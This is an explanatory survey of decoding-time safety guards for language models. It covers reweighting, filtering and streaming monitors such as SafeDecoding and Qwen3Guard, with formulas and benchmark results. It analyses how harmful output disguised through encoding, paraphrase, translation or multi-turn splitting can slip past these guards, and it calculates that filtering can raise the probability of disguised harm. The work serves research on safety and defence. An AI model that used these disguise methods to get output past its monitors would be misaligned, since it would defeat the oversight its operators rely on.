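# Can decoding-time safety guards be bypassed by putting harm into tokens they rate safe?

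## What a decoding-time guard is and what counts as bypassing it

A decoding-time guard is a safety mechanism that acts while a language model is producing text. It can change the odds of the next word, forbid some words, or stop the answer partway. Developers add such guards because training does not make a model refuse every dangerous request, and because users who watch the text appear can read it before a check on the finished answer runs. However, the guard has to work from fragments, while the harm in a passage depends on what a reader can do with the whole. Someone who wants forbidden material may therefore try to get it in a form whose parts each look harmless.

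### How a language model produces text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, until the pick is a special token that marks the end. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trace these probabilities to statistical regularities that the model picks up from its training text. The probability of a complete answer of n tokens is a product, with one factor for each step:

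P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, distinguishes it from both training and prompt writing. Suppose that after "The soup was" a model gives 50% to "hot", 30% to "cold", 15% to "salty" and 5% to everything else. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it writes "hot". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "cold" about 30% of the time. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities before drawing. With k = 2, "hot" rises to 62.5% and "cold" to 37.5%. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. The temperature setting makes the whole distribution flatter (more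 random) or sharper.

Two features of this process matter for safety: the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries, and each token is chosen without considering later ones. Wang and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can therefore miss a very likely word that follows an unlikely one. A safety rule that scores one token at a time has the same limit. The model's base policy is its next-token probabilities before any guard changes them.

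### Where a guard sits and what it can do

Developers can add safety measures at four points. During training, they filter the data, reward answers that human raters prefer, and teach the model to resist known attacks. A classifier can screen the prompt before the model sees it, and another can check the finished answer before or after delivery. A decoding-time guard works between these two checks, while the model is writing the answer. Developers usually combine several of these measures so that if one fails, another may still work, which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) calls defence-in-depth.

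Decoding-time guards check text as the model writes it because checking only the prompt or the finished answer leaves gaps. A prompt classifier checks only the prompt, but Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) note in *HaloGuard 2.0* that the answer to a harmless question can drift into dangerous detail several paragraphs in. A check on the finished answer covers the full text, but by then the user may have read it. Holding the text back until the check is complete prevents this but delays the answer for every user.

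There are three things a guard can do during decoding:

- Reweighting raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, as in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), where a small model with safety training changes the output of a larger one.
- Filtering sets the probability of certain tokens to zero, so that the model has to continue with one of the remaining ones.
- Stopping leaves the probabilities alone and ends the answer once a monitor's estimate of harm passes a threshold.

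Guards that stop the answer often use a streaming classifier, a separate model or probe that scores the answer as it is generated. These classifiers vary a good deal in how often they score. *HaloGuard 2.0* produces a score at every token. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) checks a random 20% of steps and returns a fixed refusal if a check fails. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wait for the end of each sentence because, they argue, single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict.

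On any of these schedules, the guard can check only the text generated so far. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two opposite errors to this limit, blocking sensitive but harmless answers and missing real attacks. For example, the same opening to a chemistry answer can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

A guard may also learn to ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested a first version of their guard on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it was scoring the prompt. Almost 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone was enough to do well in training. They added a second round of training to correct this.

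### Four kinds of disguise

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks use pressure or trickery to get an answer in plain words, which an output guard has a fair chance of catching. Disguised harm is harder to catch. It is harmful content in a form that the guard rates safe but the recipient can still use, and it comes in four classes.

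Encoding replaces ordinary writing with a cipher or other notation that the recipient can decode. Paraphrase keeps ordinary writing but replaces the revealing words with neutral or indirect ones. Using another language means translating the content into one that the guard handles less well, typically one with little text in its training data. In the last class, several turns, the wording may be plain, and the harm comes from combining individually harmless answers.

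All four appear in the research on attacks, where the disguise usually covers the request. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, group hidden wording, translation and encoding as "implicit" jailbreaks and treat conversations over several turns separately. For a decoding-time guard, the form of the answer matters more than the form of the request. If a disguised request produces a plain answer, it has got past the prompt check and the model's training, but the guard still has readable text to score. If the answer is disguised too, the guard has much less evidence of harm. Reported success rates often mix the two situations, so they are an uncertain guide to how well an output guard would work.

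A disguise's age also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists disguises from most of these classes and adds that many current models resist most of the methods on its list, but that people keep finding new ones.

### What counts as a bypass

An attacker has bypassed a guard when the recipient ends up with usable harmful content, whatever the text looks like. This includes an encoded answer that the recipient can decode, a set of individually harmless answers that combine into a dangerous one, and an answer that the guard stops only after the useful part has been displayed. Some researchers have used less strict definitions. *JailMeter* (2026) compares the criteria in well-known jailbreak studies and finds that some count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, others any reply that addresses the request, and others any breach of a safety policy.

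A reply can look more or less harmful than it is. Mu (2026) observes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can be full of toxic language and never answer the question. A harmful answer may also use neutral language throughout. Lenin and colleagues similarly note that harmful and legitimate answers on weapons or malware share topics and vocabulary but differ in how specific and actionable they are.

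Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, put numbers on the gap. Five people rated how far each of 1,361 answers gave in to a forbidden request, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team compared automatic scores with the human ones. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average. A commercial moderation classifier, which flags text that looks harmful, erred the other way. On the answers that people had rated at least partly harmful, its verdicts were off by 0.76 on average, so it was missing most of what mattered. Their own scoring rule follows usefulness:

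score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a fluent reply that is neither specific nor convincing.

The rule also deals with disguised output that is too garbled to use. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into a little-used language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then tested 37 jailbreak methods where refusal could not affect the result, by putting forbidden questions to a model without safety training and ordinary exam questions to GPT-4o. In both settings, the methods that best overcame refusals tended to make the answers worse.

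This does limit disguise, though the limit is probably shrinking. A model that is better at ciphers and rare languages should lose less when it writes in them, and the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Even in that study, picking the best of the 37 methods for each question gave average scores of 0.95 or higher on all three safety-trained models.

### Who the attackers are

The weakest attacker is an ordinary user who types requests and sees only the answers. This person knows nothing about the guard's scores or thresholds and gives up after a few tries.

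A user who can try many times is far more likely to succeed, even if the attempts never improve. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case with p = 1% and n = 392, where the chance is about 98%. Real attackers are also adaptive, meaning they watch how the guard reacts and change the next attempt accordingly, so p may rise along the way. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of late 2025, sophisticated attackers with ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. This figure is only a rough guide here because it comes from prompt injection, a related kind of attack that uses specially designed inputs, and describes whole systems, not decoding-time guards alone.

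Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, can run the model on their own machine with their own sampling software and leave the guard out. They don't need to disguise harmful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that safeguards on openly released models are easier to remove, and that people can use such models where nobody is monitoring. Whether a decoding-time guard can withstand disguise therefore matters mainly for models that a company runs on its own servers.

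### Counting successes and false alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the attacker obtains the forbidden content. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose testers try each of 100 harmful goals ten times, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts produce usable harmful content, covering 20 different goals. The success rate is 3% by attempts and 20% by goals. Chouldechova and colleagues show that published comparisons have gone wrong by mixing the two kinds of measure, crediting one method with its best result out of 392 and its rival with the result of a single try.

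A false positive is a harmless exchange that the guard blocks or alters. If the guard in the example also handles 10,000 harmless conversations and interrupts 50 of them, its false positive rate is 0.5%. On a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, that rate means 50,000 interruptions. A guard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be worthless, so each rate means little without the other.

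Streaming makes false positives harder to avoid because one mistaken flag anywhere in a long answer ends it. Yu and colleagues count a safe answer as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point, and report a rate of 7.41% for their own system. The rate for a rival guard that scores every token ranged from 3.8% to 15.3% across their five test sets, so a single false positive rate for a guard may be misleading.

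The judge that decides which attacks succeeded also makes errors, and when few attacks succeed, its false successes can outnumber the real ones. Mu compared six automatic judges with human verdicts. On the data set that included refusals, even the best judge counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, the 970 failures in the example would add about 56 false successes to the 30 real ones, raising a true rate of 3% to a reported 8.6%. The inflation may be smaller in practice, because many failures are flat refusals, which are easier to judge than disguised answers. On the other data set, which left out refusals, people rated only 73 of 330 answers as successful attacks, and most of the judges were noticeably less precise.

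### The question and the evidence

The question is whether harmful content still reaches the recipient when an attacker encodes it, paraphrases it, translates it or spreads it over several turns, so that each token looks safe to the guard. Some of the evidence is theoretical. We can calculate from the guards' formulas where probability goes when a guard removes a token, and there are theorems about what output filters can and cannot do. Computer security supplies a design standard, the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to something protected, resists tampering and is simple enough to verify. The rest of the evidence comes from benchmark experiments, red-teaming of production classifiers (in which paid or invited attackers look for weaknesses) and outside tests of released models. The theoretical results apply only where their assumptions hold. Tests examine real systems,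 but finding no bypass is weak evidence of safety, because red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

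## How the guards reweight, filter and stop tokens

A decoding-time guard acts on the next token before the rest of the answer exists. Some guards rely on a more cautious model, others on a forecast of the finished answer or a classifier trained on labelled text. This choice affects which disguises could get past a guard, so the formulas and training data matter as much as the test results.

### Mixing in a safety-tuned copy

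*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that when a jailbreak works, the most likely first token is usually one like "Sure", which begins a compliant answer. Tokens like "Sorry", which begin a refusal, still rank near the top. A guard can therefore produce a refusal by raising the probabilities of these refusal tokens.

To learn which tokens to raise, they made a safety-tuned copy of the model. They put 36 harmful requests from 18 categories to the original, used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that refused, and trained the copy further on those refusals. At each guarded step, both models compute probabilities for the next token. The guard lists the top k tokens of each model and increases k until at least c tokens appear on both lists. The next token has to come from this shared set, in which each candidate x gets a score:

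P(x) = p(x) + α × (p′(x) − p(x))

Here p(x) is the token's probability under the original model, p′(x) is its probability under the safety-tuned copy, and α sets the guard's strength. The scores equal the original model's probabilities at α = 0 and the copy's at α = 1, and larger values of α exaggerate the difference between the two. The main tests used α = 3 and c = 5. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 5%, while the copy gives them 20% and 70%. "Sure" then scores 0.8 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −1.0 and "Sorry" scores 0.05 + 3 × (0.7 − 0.05) = 2.0, so greedy decoding picks "Sorry". Random sampling would first require converting the scores into valid probabilities.

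If both models give a token the same probability, the difference is zero and the score stays at p(x), however harmful the text that follows. The guard therefore works only where the copy's probabilities differ from the original's, and those differences come from training the copy on refusals to 36 requests.

On Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, six jailbreak methods succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without the guard and 0% to 9% with it. The team counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which favors a guard built to produce such phrases. But GPT-4 also rated the answers less harmful with the guard. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), the six methods averaged 3.6 to 4.9 without it and 1.1 to 1.4 with it.

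Xu and colleagues applied the guard to only the first two tokens and then let the original model continue alone, so the guard added just 3% to 7% to the time per token. Running it throughout would have taken longer and, they argue, made the model too cautious with ordinary users. But because the guard stopped so early, the model began by refusing and then complied in 31 of 250 answers.

### Why early designs aimed at the first tokens

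Two tokens are often enough because of how models learn to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

One study compared the safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their versions from before that training. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Across 330 harmful answers, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. After those first tokens, the safety-trained model continued a harmful answer much as the earlier version would.

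The opening also had a large effect on models with no safety training. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, a refusal is normally followed by more refusal, so the model had already learned the pattern. Conversely, when the researchers started the answer with harmful text, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

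Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Training that rewards the model's own answers doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to abandon.

This makes the first tokens an efficient place for a guard if the danger is apparent at the start. A guard that acts only on the first two tokens has no effect on an answer that starts harmlessly and becomes dangerous in its third paragraph.

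### Extending the mix to the whole answer

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* keeps the mixing formula but applies it throughout the answer. It replaces the full-size copy with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to break off a harmful answer even after starting one. The small model also saves time, because it can draft several tokens ahead for the large model to check in a single pass.

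Simply swapping the small model into the earlier formula did not work. A large α dragged the quality of the answers down towards the small model's level, while a small α left the large model unsafe. The method therefore switches between two modes according to how well the models agree. For every block of b tokens it computes a match ratio:

β = (drafted tokens that the mixed distribution accepts) / b

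For ordinary requests, both models tend to answer helpfully and β stays high. The next token then normally comes from the tokens that both models rank highly, and α is low (0.3 in the Llama 2 tests). For a harmful request, the small model tends to draft a refusal while the large one complies, so β drops. If β falls below a threshold, the guard raises α to 0.8 and accepts candidates from either model's list. It can then select a refusal even if the large model ranks it very low.

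The researchers tested this on answers that already began with harmful text. After a 10-token opening, Llama 2 7B continued harmfully in 33.0% of cases without a guard, 33.9% with SafeDecoding and 3.6% with the new method. After 40 tokens, the rate was 9.7% with the new method and 33.3% with SafeDecoding. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, the model refused 20.0% of prompts without a guard, 20.8% with the new method and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. Drafting cut the time per token by 8% to 29%, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

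Disagreement between the models is only an indirect sign of harm, since a small model can also disagree with a large one about a problem it can't solve. Disguised harm is a concern when the models agree. If the small model complies with a disguised request that it would have refused in plain words, β stays high and the guard remains in its permissive mode.

### Tilting the odds by expected safety

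Other reweighting guards estimate safety directly instead of borrowing it from a second model's refusals. They use a value function, written here for a prompt X and the first t tokens of the answer:

V(X, y₁ … yₜ) = P(r = 1 | X, y₁ … yₜ)

The outcome r is 1 if the finished answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and the probability assumes that the base policy writes the rest. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, describe a formula that several earlier guards share, the exponential tilt:

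q(yₜ) = π(yₜ) × exp(λVₜ) / Z

In this formula, π(yₜ) is the base policy's probability for the token yₜ, Vₜ is the value after adding that token, and λ is the strength of the tilt. Z is the sum of π(yₜ) × exp(λVₜ) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When λ = 0, the probabilities are the same as the base policy's. The new distribution exactly maximises the expected value minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base policy.

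Suppose the base policy gives 90% to a dangerous token with V = 0.1 and 10% to a safer one with V = 0.9. The dangerous token's probability falls to 64.5% at λ = 2 and to 0.3% at λ = 10. The tilt multiplies the odds between two tokens by exp(λ × the difference in their values). Since V lies between 0 and 1, this factor can't exceed exp(λ), so the tilt can make a dangerous token very rare but can't reduce its probability to zero.

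The tilt also alters harmless choices. At λ = 10, it raises the odds of a token with V = 0.99 relative to one with V = 0.95 by about 50%, even though either would very probably lead to a safe answer. Such changes can affect style and helpfulness with little benefit to safety. Einbinder and colleagues object that the earlier methods don't limit how often they happen.

### Removing tokens below a threshold

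Their alternative, value-filtered decoding, replaces the tilt with a cut-off c between 0 and 1:

π_c(yₜ) = π(yₜ) / Z_c if Vₜ ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z_c is the total probability that the base policy gives to tokens with Vₜ ≥ c. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 while keeping their proportions. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy of any distribution that gives zero probability to tokens below the threshold. In the example above, c = 0.5 removes the dangerous token altogether.

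The paper proves that, if V is known exactly, the filtered model is at least as likely as the unfiltered one to give a safe answer to any given prompt. This holds because the value before a token is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base policy, and dropping the lowest values can only raise an average. Under the same assumption, the probability of a safe ending is at least c after each token that the filtered model picks.

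With an exact V, the guarantee is much stronger than that floor, because the filtered model would never finish an unsafe answer as long as there is an acceptable first token. V is either 0 or 1 once the answer is complete, so any c above 0 removes the tokens that would take it to 0. The filter can't run out of tokens before then, because if V averages at least c across the possible next tokens, at least one of them has a V of at least c.

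The last theorem limits unnecessary interventions. It counts a safe answer as disturbed if V dips below c anywhere along it:

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

Here p is the base model's probability of answering a given prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts that produced the safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 2.8% at c = 0.2, 11.1% at c = 0.5 and 44.4% at c = 0.8. The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending as each safe answer is generated. These odds stay the same on average from one token to the next, and Ville's inequality limits how often such a quantity rises far above its starting value. The limit becomes useless for prompts that often get unsafe answers, reaching 100% when p and c are both 0.5.

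### When the value function is only an estimate

In practice nobody has the exact V, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small network that takes the model's hidden states as input. These are the internal numbers the model computes at each token. They trained the network to predict whether the finished answer would be safe, using labels from another language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The guard therefore depends on the judge as well as the network. If the judge rates a harmful answer safe because it doesn't recognize the disguised harm, r is 1, and the network learns to assign high values to the tokens that lead to that answer. More training would only make the network better at predicting the judge's wrong rating.

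Using an estimate also breaks the guarantees. The paper proposes conformal risk control to repair the one on unnecessary interventions. The operator collects a separate set of safe answers, computes the estimated values along each one, and sets c so that the share of safe answers the guard disturbs stays below a chosen rate. Because this calibration uses only safe answers, it does not limit how many unsafe answers get through.

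The filter tolerates some errors better than the tilt. If no estimate is off by more than 0.1, and every candidate's true value is more than 0.1 away from c, the filter makes the same decisions as it would with the true values. Under the tilt, the same errors can move up to 10% of the total probability at λ = 2 and up to 46% at λ = 10. But the filter can do much worse near the threshold. If a token with 90% of the base probability is just below c, a small overestimate restores all 90%. These calculations assume a known maximum error, but an attacker can look for inputs on which the estimate is badly wrong.

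Scoring the whole vocabulary at each step would be slow, so the working version draws up to K candidates from the base policy and takes the first whose estimated value reaches c. If all K fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate. The guard can therefore output a token that it has scored as unsafe, and it never ends the answer.

The team tested the filter on three sets of safety prompts, without attacks designed to fool the estimate. The share of answers rated harmless rose from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. The team set the permitted rate of disturbed safe answers at 45%, 85% and 65% respectively. A disturbed answer may still be useful, but these settings allow the guard to intervene often. The same model labelled the training answers and judged the test answers, so the results wouldn't reveal harm that this model misses.

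The exponential tilt did worse in the same comparison, at 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. But it ran at λ = 0.2, where it can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. The comparison therefore shows that the filter beats a mild tilt, but is less informative about a strong one.

### Monitors that stop the answer

Several streaming classifiers are language models that read the answer's text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the Streaming Content Monitor, built on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The monitor gives every token a harm score and stops the answer once k tokens have scored above a threshold.

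A higher k causes fewer false alarms but misses more harmful answers. In the tests, raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) from about 0.84 to 0.98, but lowered recall (the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught) from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never resets, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach k than a short one.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that rates each token safe, controversial or unsafe. It flags the answer when two tokens in a row are controversial or unsafe, which prevents one stray rating from ending a conversation. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, which also scores the text after every token. Its tests used the same rule.

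SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, holds each sentence in a buffer while the guard checks it together with everything before it. The user sees the sentence only after the check. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so the user should notice little further delay after waiting for the first sentence. If the guard correctly flags a sentence, the user sees none of it. With a token monitor and no buffer, the user may already have seen the words that triggered the monitor.

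*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that reads the model's hidden states instead of its text. At every token, a small component picks several of the model's layers to read, since the most useful signs of danger may be in different layers at different moments. Two other components combine the readings across layers and track the risk from token to token. The whole guard has about 16 million trainable parameters, compared with billions for many text monitors, because the model being guarded has already done most of the computation. But the operator needs access to the model's internals and has to train a new guard for each model, whereas a text monitor can work with any model.

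### Teaching a monitor where harm begins

Most public safety datasets label only whole answers, but a streaming classifier has to detect when an answer becomes harmful. Copying the label "harmful" to every token in a harmful answer would train the classifier to rate even an opening "The" as harmful.

Li and colleagues used grammar to get finer labels. A language model marked the harmful sentences in a set of 29,000 prompt–answer pairs called FineHarm, and the team then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. During training they added a penalty for contradicting the verdict on the whole answer:

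penalty = −log(1 − h + h × m)

Here h is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest harm score of any single token. If h is close to 1 and m is close to 0, the penalty is very large, so a harmful answer needs at least one token with a high score. The labels are crude because an ordinary noun counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. The team acknowledges that the method may miss harm that depends on more complex meaning. A paraphrase in neutral words could exploit this weakness.

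Qwen Team looked for the token at which an answer becomes unsafe. Several language models continued each opening of an unsafe answer, and the full-text version of Qwen3Guard rated the continuations. An opening counted as unsafe if at least 85% of its continuations were rated unsafe or controversial and a large judge model also found the opening itself unsafe. The judge was necessary because models may continue even a harmless opening with unsafe text. The team labeled the first token at which an opening met both conditions, and every token after it, as harmful.

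StreamGuard uses continuations too, but drops the requirement that the opening already be harmful. Its training target is a forecast:

target = (O₁ + O₂ + … + O_M) / M

M is the number of continuations, and each O is a judge's harm score for one completed answer, from 0 to 1. The reference version used 16 continuations for each opening, four from each of four models. Apart from the choice of models that write the continuations, this is the value function with expected harm in place of the probability of safety. An opening such as "first you must" can score high if the prompt makes a harmful continuation likely. Kavumba and colleagues note that Anthropic's classifiers also learn from partial answers to anticipate harm, but each partial answer carries the finished answer's label.

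StreamGuard used Qwen3Guard, the model family it was later compared against, to judge its forecasts. StreamGuard can average out some of the judge's random errors, but if the judge consistently rates disguised harm as safe, the training target for that harm will also be low.

Yu and colleagues instead annotated partial conversations. Their dataset has 62,000 full and partial conversations, each marked with the risk so far and the type of harm. They took more samples around the first unsafe sentence, where the right verdict changes.

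ADTGuard needs only whole-answer labels and works out the finer ones by itself. In the first round of training every token in a harmful answer has a target of 1. In later rounds the target for token t is:

qₜ = β + (1 − β) × cₜ

Here cₜ is the share of the total rise in the guard's risk score that had happened by token t, using scores from the previous round. (This β is a weight that shrinks with each round and is unrelated to the match ratio.) Suppose the score rose only twice, by 0.2 at token 10 and by 0.6 at token 30. With β = 0.5, the targets are 0.5 before token 10, 0.625 from token 10 to token 29, and 1 from token 30 onward. The method avoids costly annotation, but the guard is partly trained on its own earlier scores, so a mistake about where the harm began can carry over into the next round.

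### How early the monitors fire

The 7-billion-parameter version of the Streaming Content Monitor achieved an F1 score of 97.5% on the part of FineHarm set aside for testing. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here averaged over harmful and harmless answers. A model of the same size trained on complete answers scored 92.8% when it could read the whole answer, but 78.6% when it had to judge incomplete ones, so training on partial text made a large difference. On average the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, and it caught over 80% of them within the first 30%. The training and test labels came from the same procedure, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the monitor detects harm that the procedure doesn't recognise.

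To test Qwen3Guard, people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers. The streaming version's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. On 569 further samples that included the model's reasoning before the answer, the streaming version detected the harm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Reading only partial text lowered the 8-billion-parameter guard's average F1 on English answers to 81.1%, from 83.9% for the version that reads finished answers.

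Kavumba and colleagues ran StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard on the same 813 answers, counting a flag as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The figures for Qwen3Guard's stricter setting were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless XSTest answers. However, in 91% of the examples the marked sentence was the first in the answer, so the study mostly tests whether guards catch harm that is visible at once, and a guard could do well by reacting to the prompt.

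SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences, averaged over five test sets. Among the four sets that the SentGuard team didn't build, the gap to Qwen3Guard's streaming version was widest on WildGuardTest, where SentGuard caught 88.7% within two sentences and Qwen3Guard 52.8%, with false positive rates of 4.5% and 4.0%. Here too the count starts at the beginning of the answer, not where the harm starts. If the first harmful sentence is the third, a guard that flags the answer there is scored as missing it, while one that flags it earlier because of the prompt is scored as catching it. The HaloGuard team had found that its own first version flagged answers because of their prompts, so a high early detection rate doesn't always mean that a guard is detecting harm in the answer itself.

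Wei and colleagues report that ADTGuard matches or exceeds earlier safeguards across several benchmarks. They trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset, so these results measure performance on the kinds of text each detector was trained on.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle for any of these monitors, because a guard can usually finish a decision before the next token appears. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they compared, which is 24% to 97% of the time Llama 3 8B needs to generate one token and 2% to 10% of the time the 70-billion-parameter version needs.

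A guard can also respond to a flag by rolling back the text and trying again instead of stopping. Qwen Team connected their monitor to CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, deletes the unsafe passage and steers the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five retries. On a set of harmful prompts, this raised the share of safe answers from 47.5% to 85.7% and added an average wait of about 70 tokens. With the model's reasoning switched on, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%. A rollback only happens after a flag, so it doesn't help against text that the monitor rates safe.

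### What each guard does with a rejected token

The table compares the guards as their developers described or tested them. An operator could combine several of them or change what happens after a flag.

| Guard | What it reads | When it acts | What happens to a rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, by Xu and colleagues | Next-token probabilities of the model and a safety-tuned copy | First two tokens | A higher-scoring token takes its place |
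| *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* | Next-token probabilities of the model and a small safe model, and how often they agree | Every token, with a change of mode after a block of tokens | The software draws a replacement from the mixed distribution |
| Exponential tilt | Estimated value of each candidate | Every token | It becomes less likely but remains possible |
| Value-filtered decoding, by Einbinder and colleagues | Estimated value, from the model's hidden states | Every token | The software tries another candidate, and after K failures uses the one with the highest value |
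| Streaming Content Monitor, by Li and colleagues | Prompt and text so far | When the count of harmful tokens reaches k | It adds to the count, and the k-th one ends the answer |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version, by Qwen Team | Prompt and text so far | After two flagged tokens in a row | The operator can stop the answer or roll it back |
| StreamGuard, by Kavumba and colleagues | Prompt and text so far | After two high-risk scores in a row | The operator can block the rest of the answer |
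| SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues | Prompt and all sentences so far | At the end of each sentence | Its whole sentence stays in the buffer, for blocking or revision |
| ADTGuard, by Wei and colleagues | Hidden states from selected layers | At every token, before release | The operator can withhold it and intervene |

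## A calculation: where the probability goes when a guard removes tokens

When a guard filters out a token, the probabilities of the remaining tokens rise so that they still add up to 1. If one of those tokens leads to disguised harm, the guard makes that harm more likely. A guard that stops the answer doesn't have this effect. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. It treats each complete answer as a single choice.

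### Filtering and stopping compared

Suppose that for some harmful request the base policy refuses 30% of the time, gives a harmful answer in plain words 60% of the time, and gives the same content in disguised form 10% of the time. Suppose also that the guard detects every harmful answer in plain words and none of the disguised ones.

A filtering guard removes the plain answers, which leaves 40% of the original probability. Dividing by 0.40 gives:

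refusal = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

disguised harm = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

The filter cuts total harm from 70% to 25% but raises disguised harm from 10% to 25%. A guard that stopped the answer instead of removing tokens would end 60% of answers and leave disguised harm at 10%.

More generally, let r be the probability of a refusal and m the probability of harm that the guard misses. Stopping leaves the probability of harm at m, while filtering raises it to m / (r + m). The sum r + m is the share of probability that the guard lets through. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), which studies software that forces a model's output into a fixed format, calls this share the feasible mass. The smaller it is, the more filtering raises the probability of the remaining tokens.

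The exponential tilt also redistributes probability, but more gradually. If the guard assigns plain harm a value of 0 and everything else a value of 1, a tilt of λ = 2 produces 62% refusals, 21% disguised harm and 17% plain harm. As λ grows, the result approaches the filter's 75% refusals and 25% disguised harm.

Filtering keeps the proportions between the surviving answers, so disguised harm is still a third as likely as a refusal. This helps ordinary users because it preserves the model's style and helpfulness. But the base policy's probabilities depend on the prompt, and if an attacker's prompt has made disguised harm likely, the filter preserves that too.

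### When the prompt favors disguise

Suppose an attacker's prompt has already moved the model to 5% refusals, 5% plain harm and 90% disguised harm. A filter that catches only plain harm then barely reduces total harm, from 95% to 94.7%. Stopping reduces it only to 90%.

Now suppose that the guard also catches 90% of the disguised harm. Of the original probability, 9% is disguised harm that the guard misses and 5% is refusals. Stopping leaves harm at 9%. Filtering leaves it at 0.09 / 0.14, or about 64%, because so few refusals remain to take up the probability that the guard removed.

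| Base policy (refusal / plain harm / disguised harm) | What the guard catches | Harm with no guard | Harm with filtering | Harm with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 60% / 10% | All plain harm | 70% | 25% | 10% |
| 5% / 5% / 90% | All plain harm | 95% | 94.7% | 90% |
| 5% / 5% / 90% | All plain harm and 90% of disguised harm | 95% | 64.3% | 9% |

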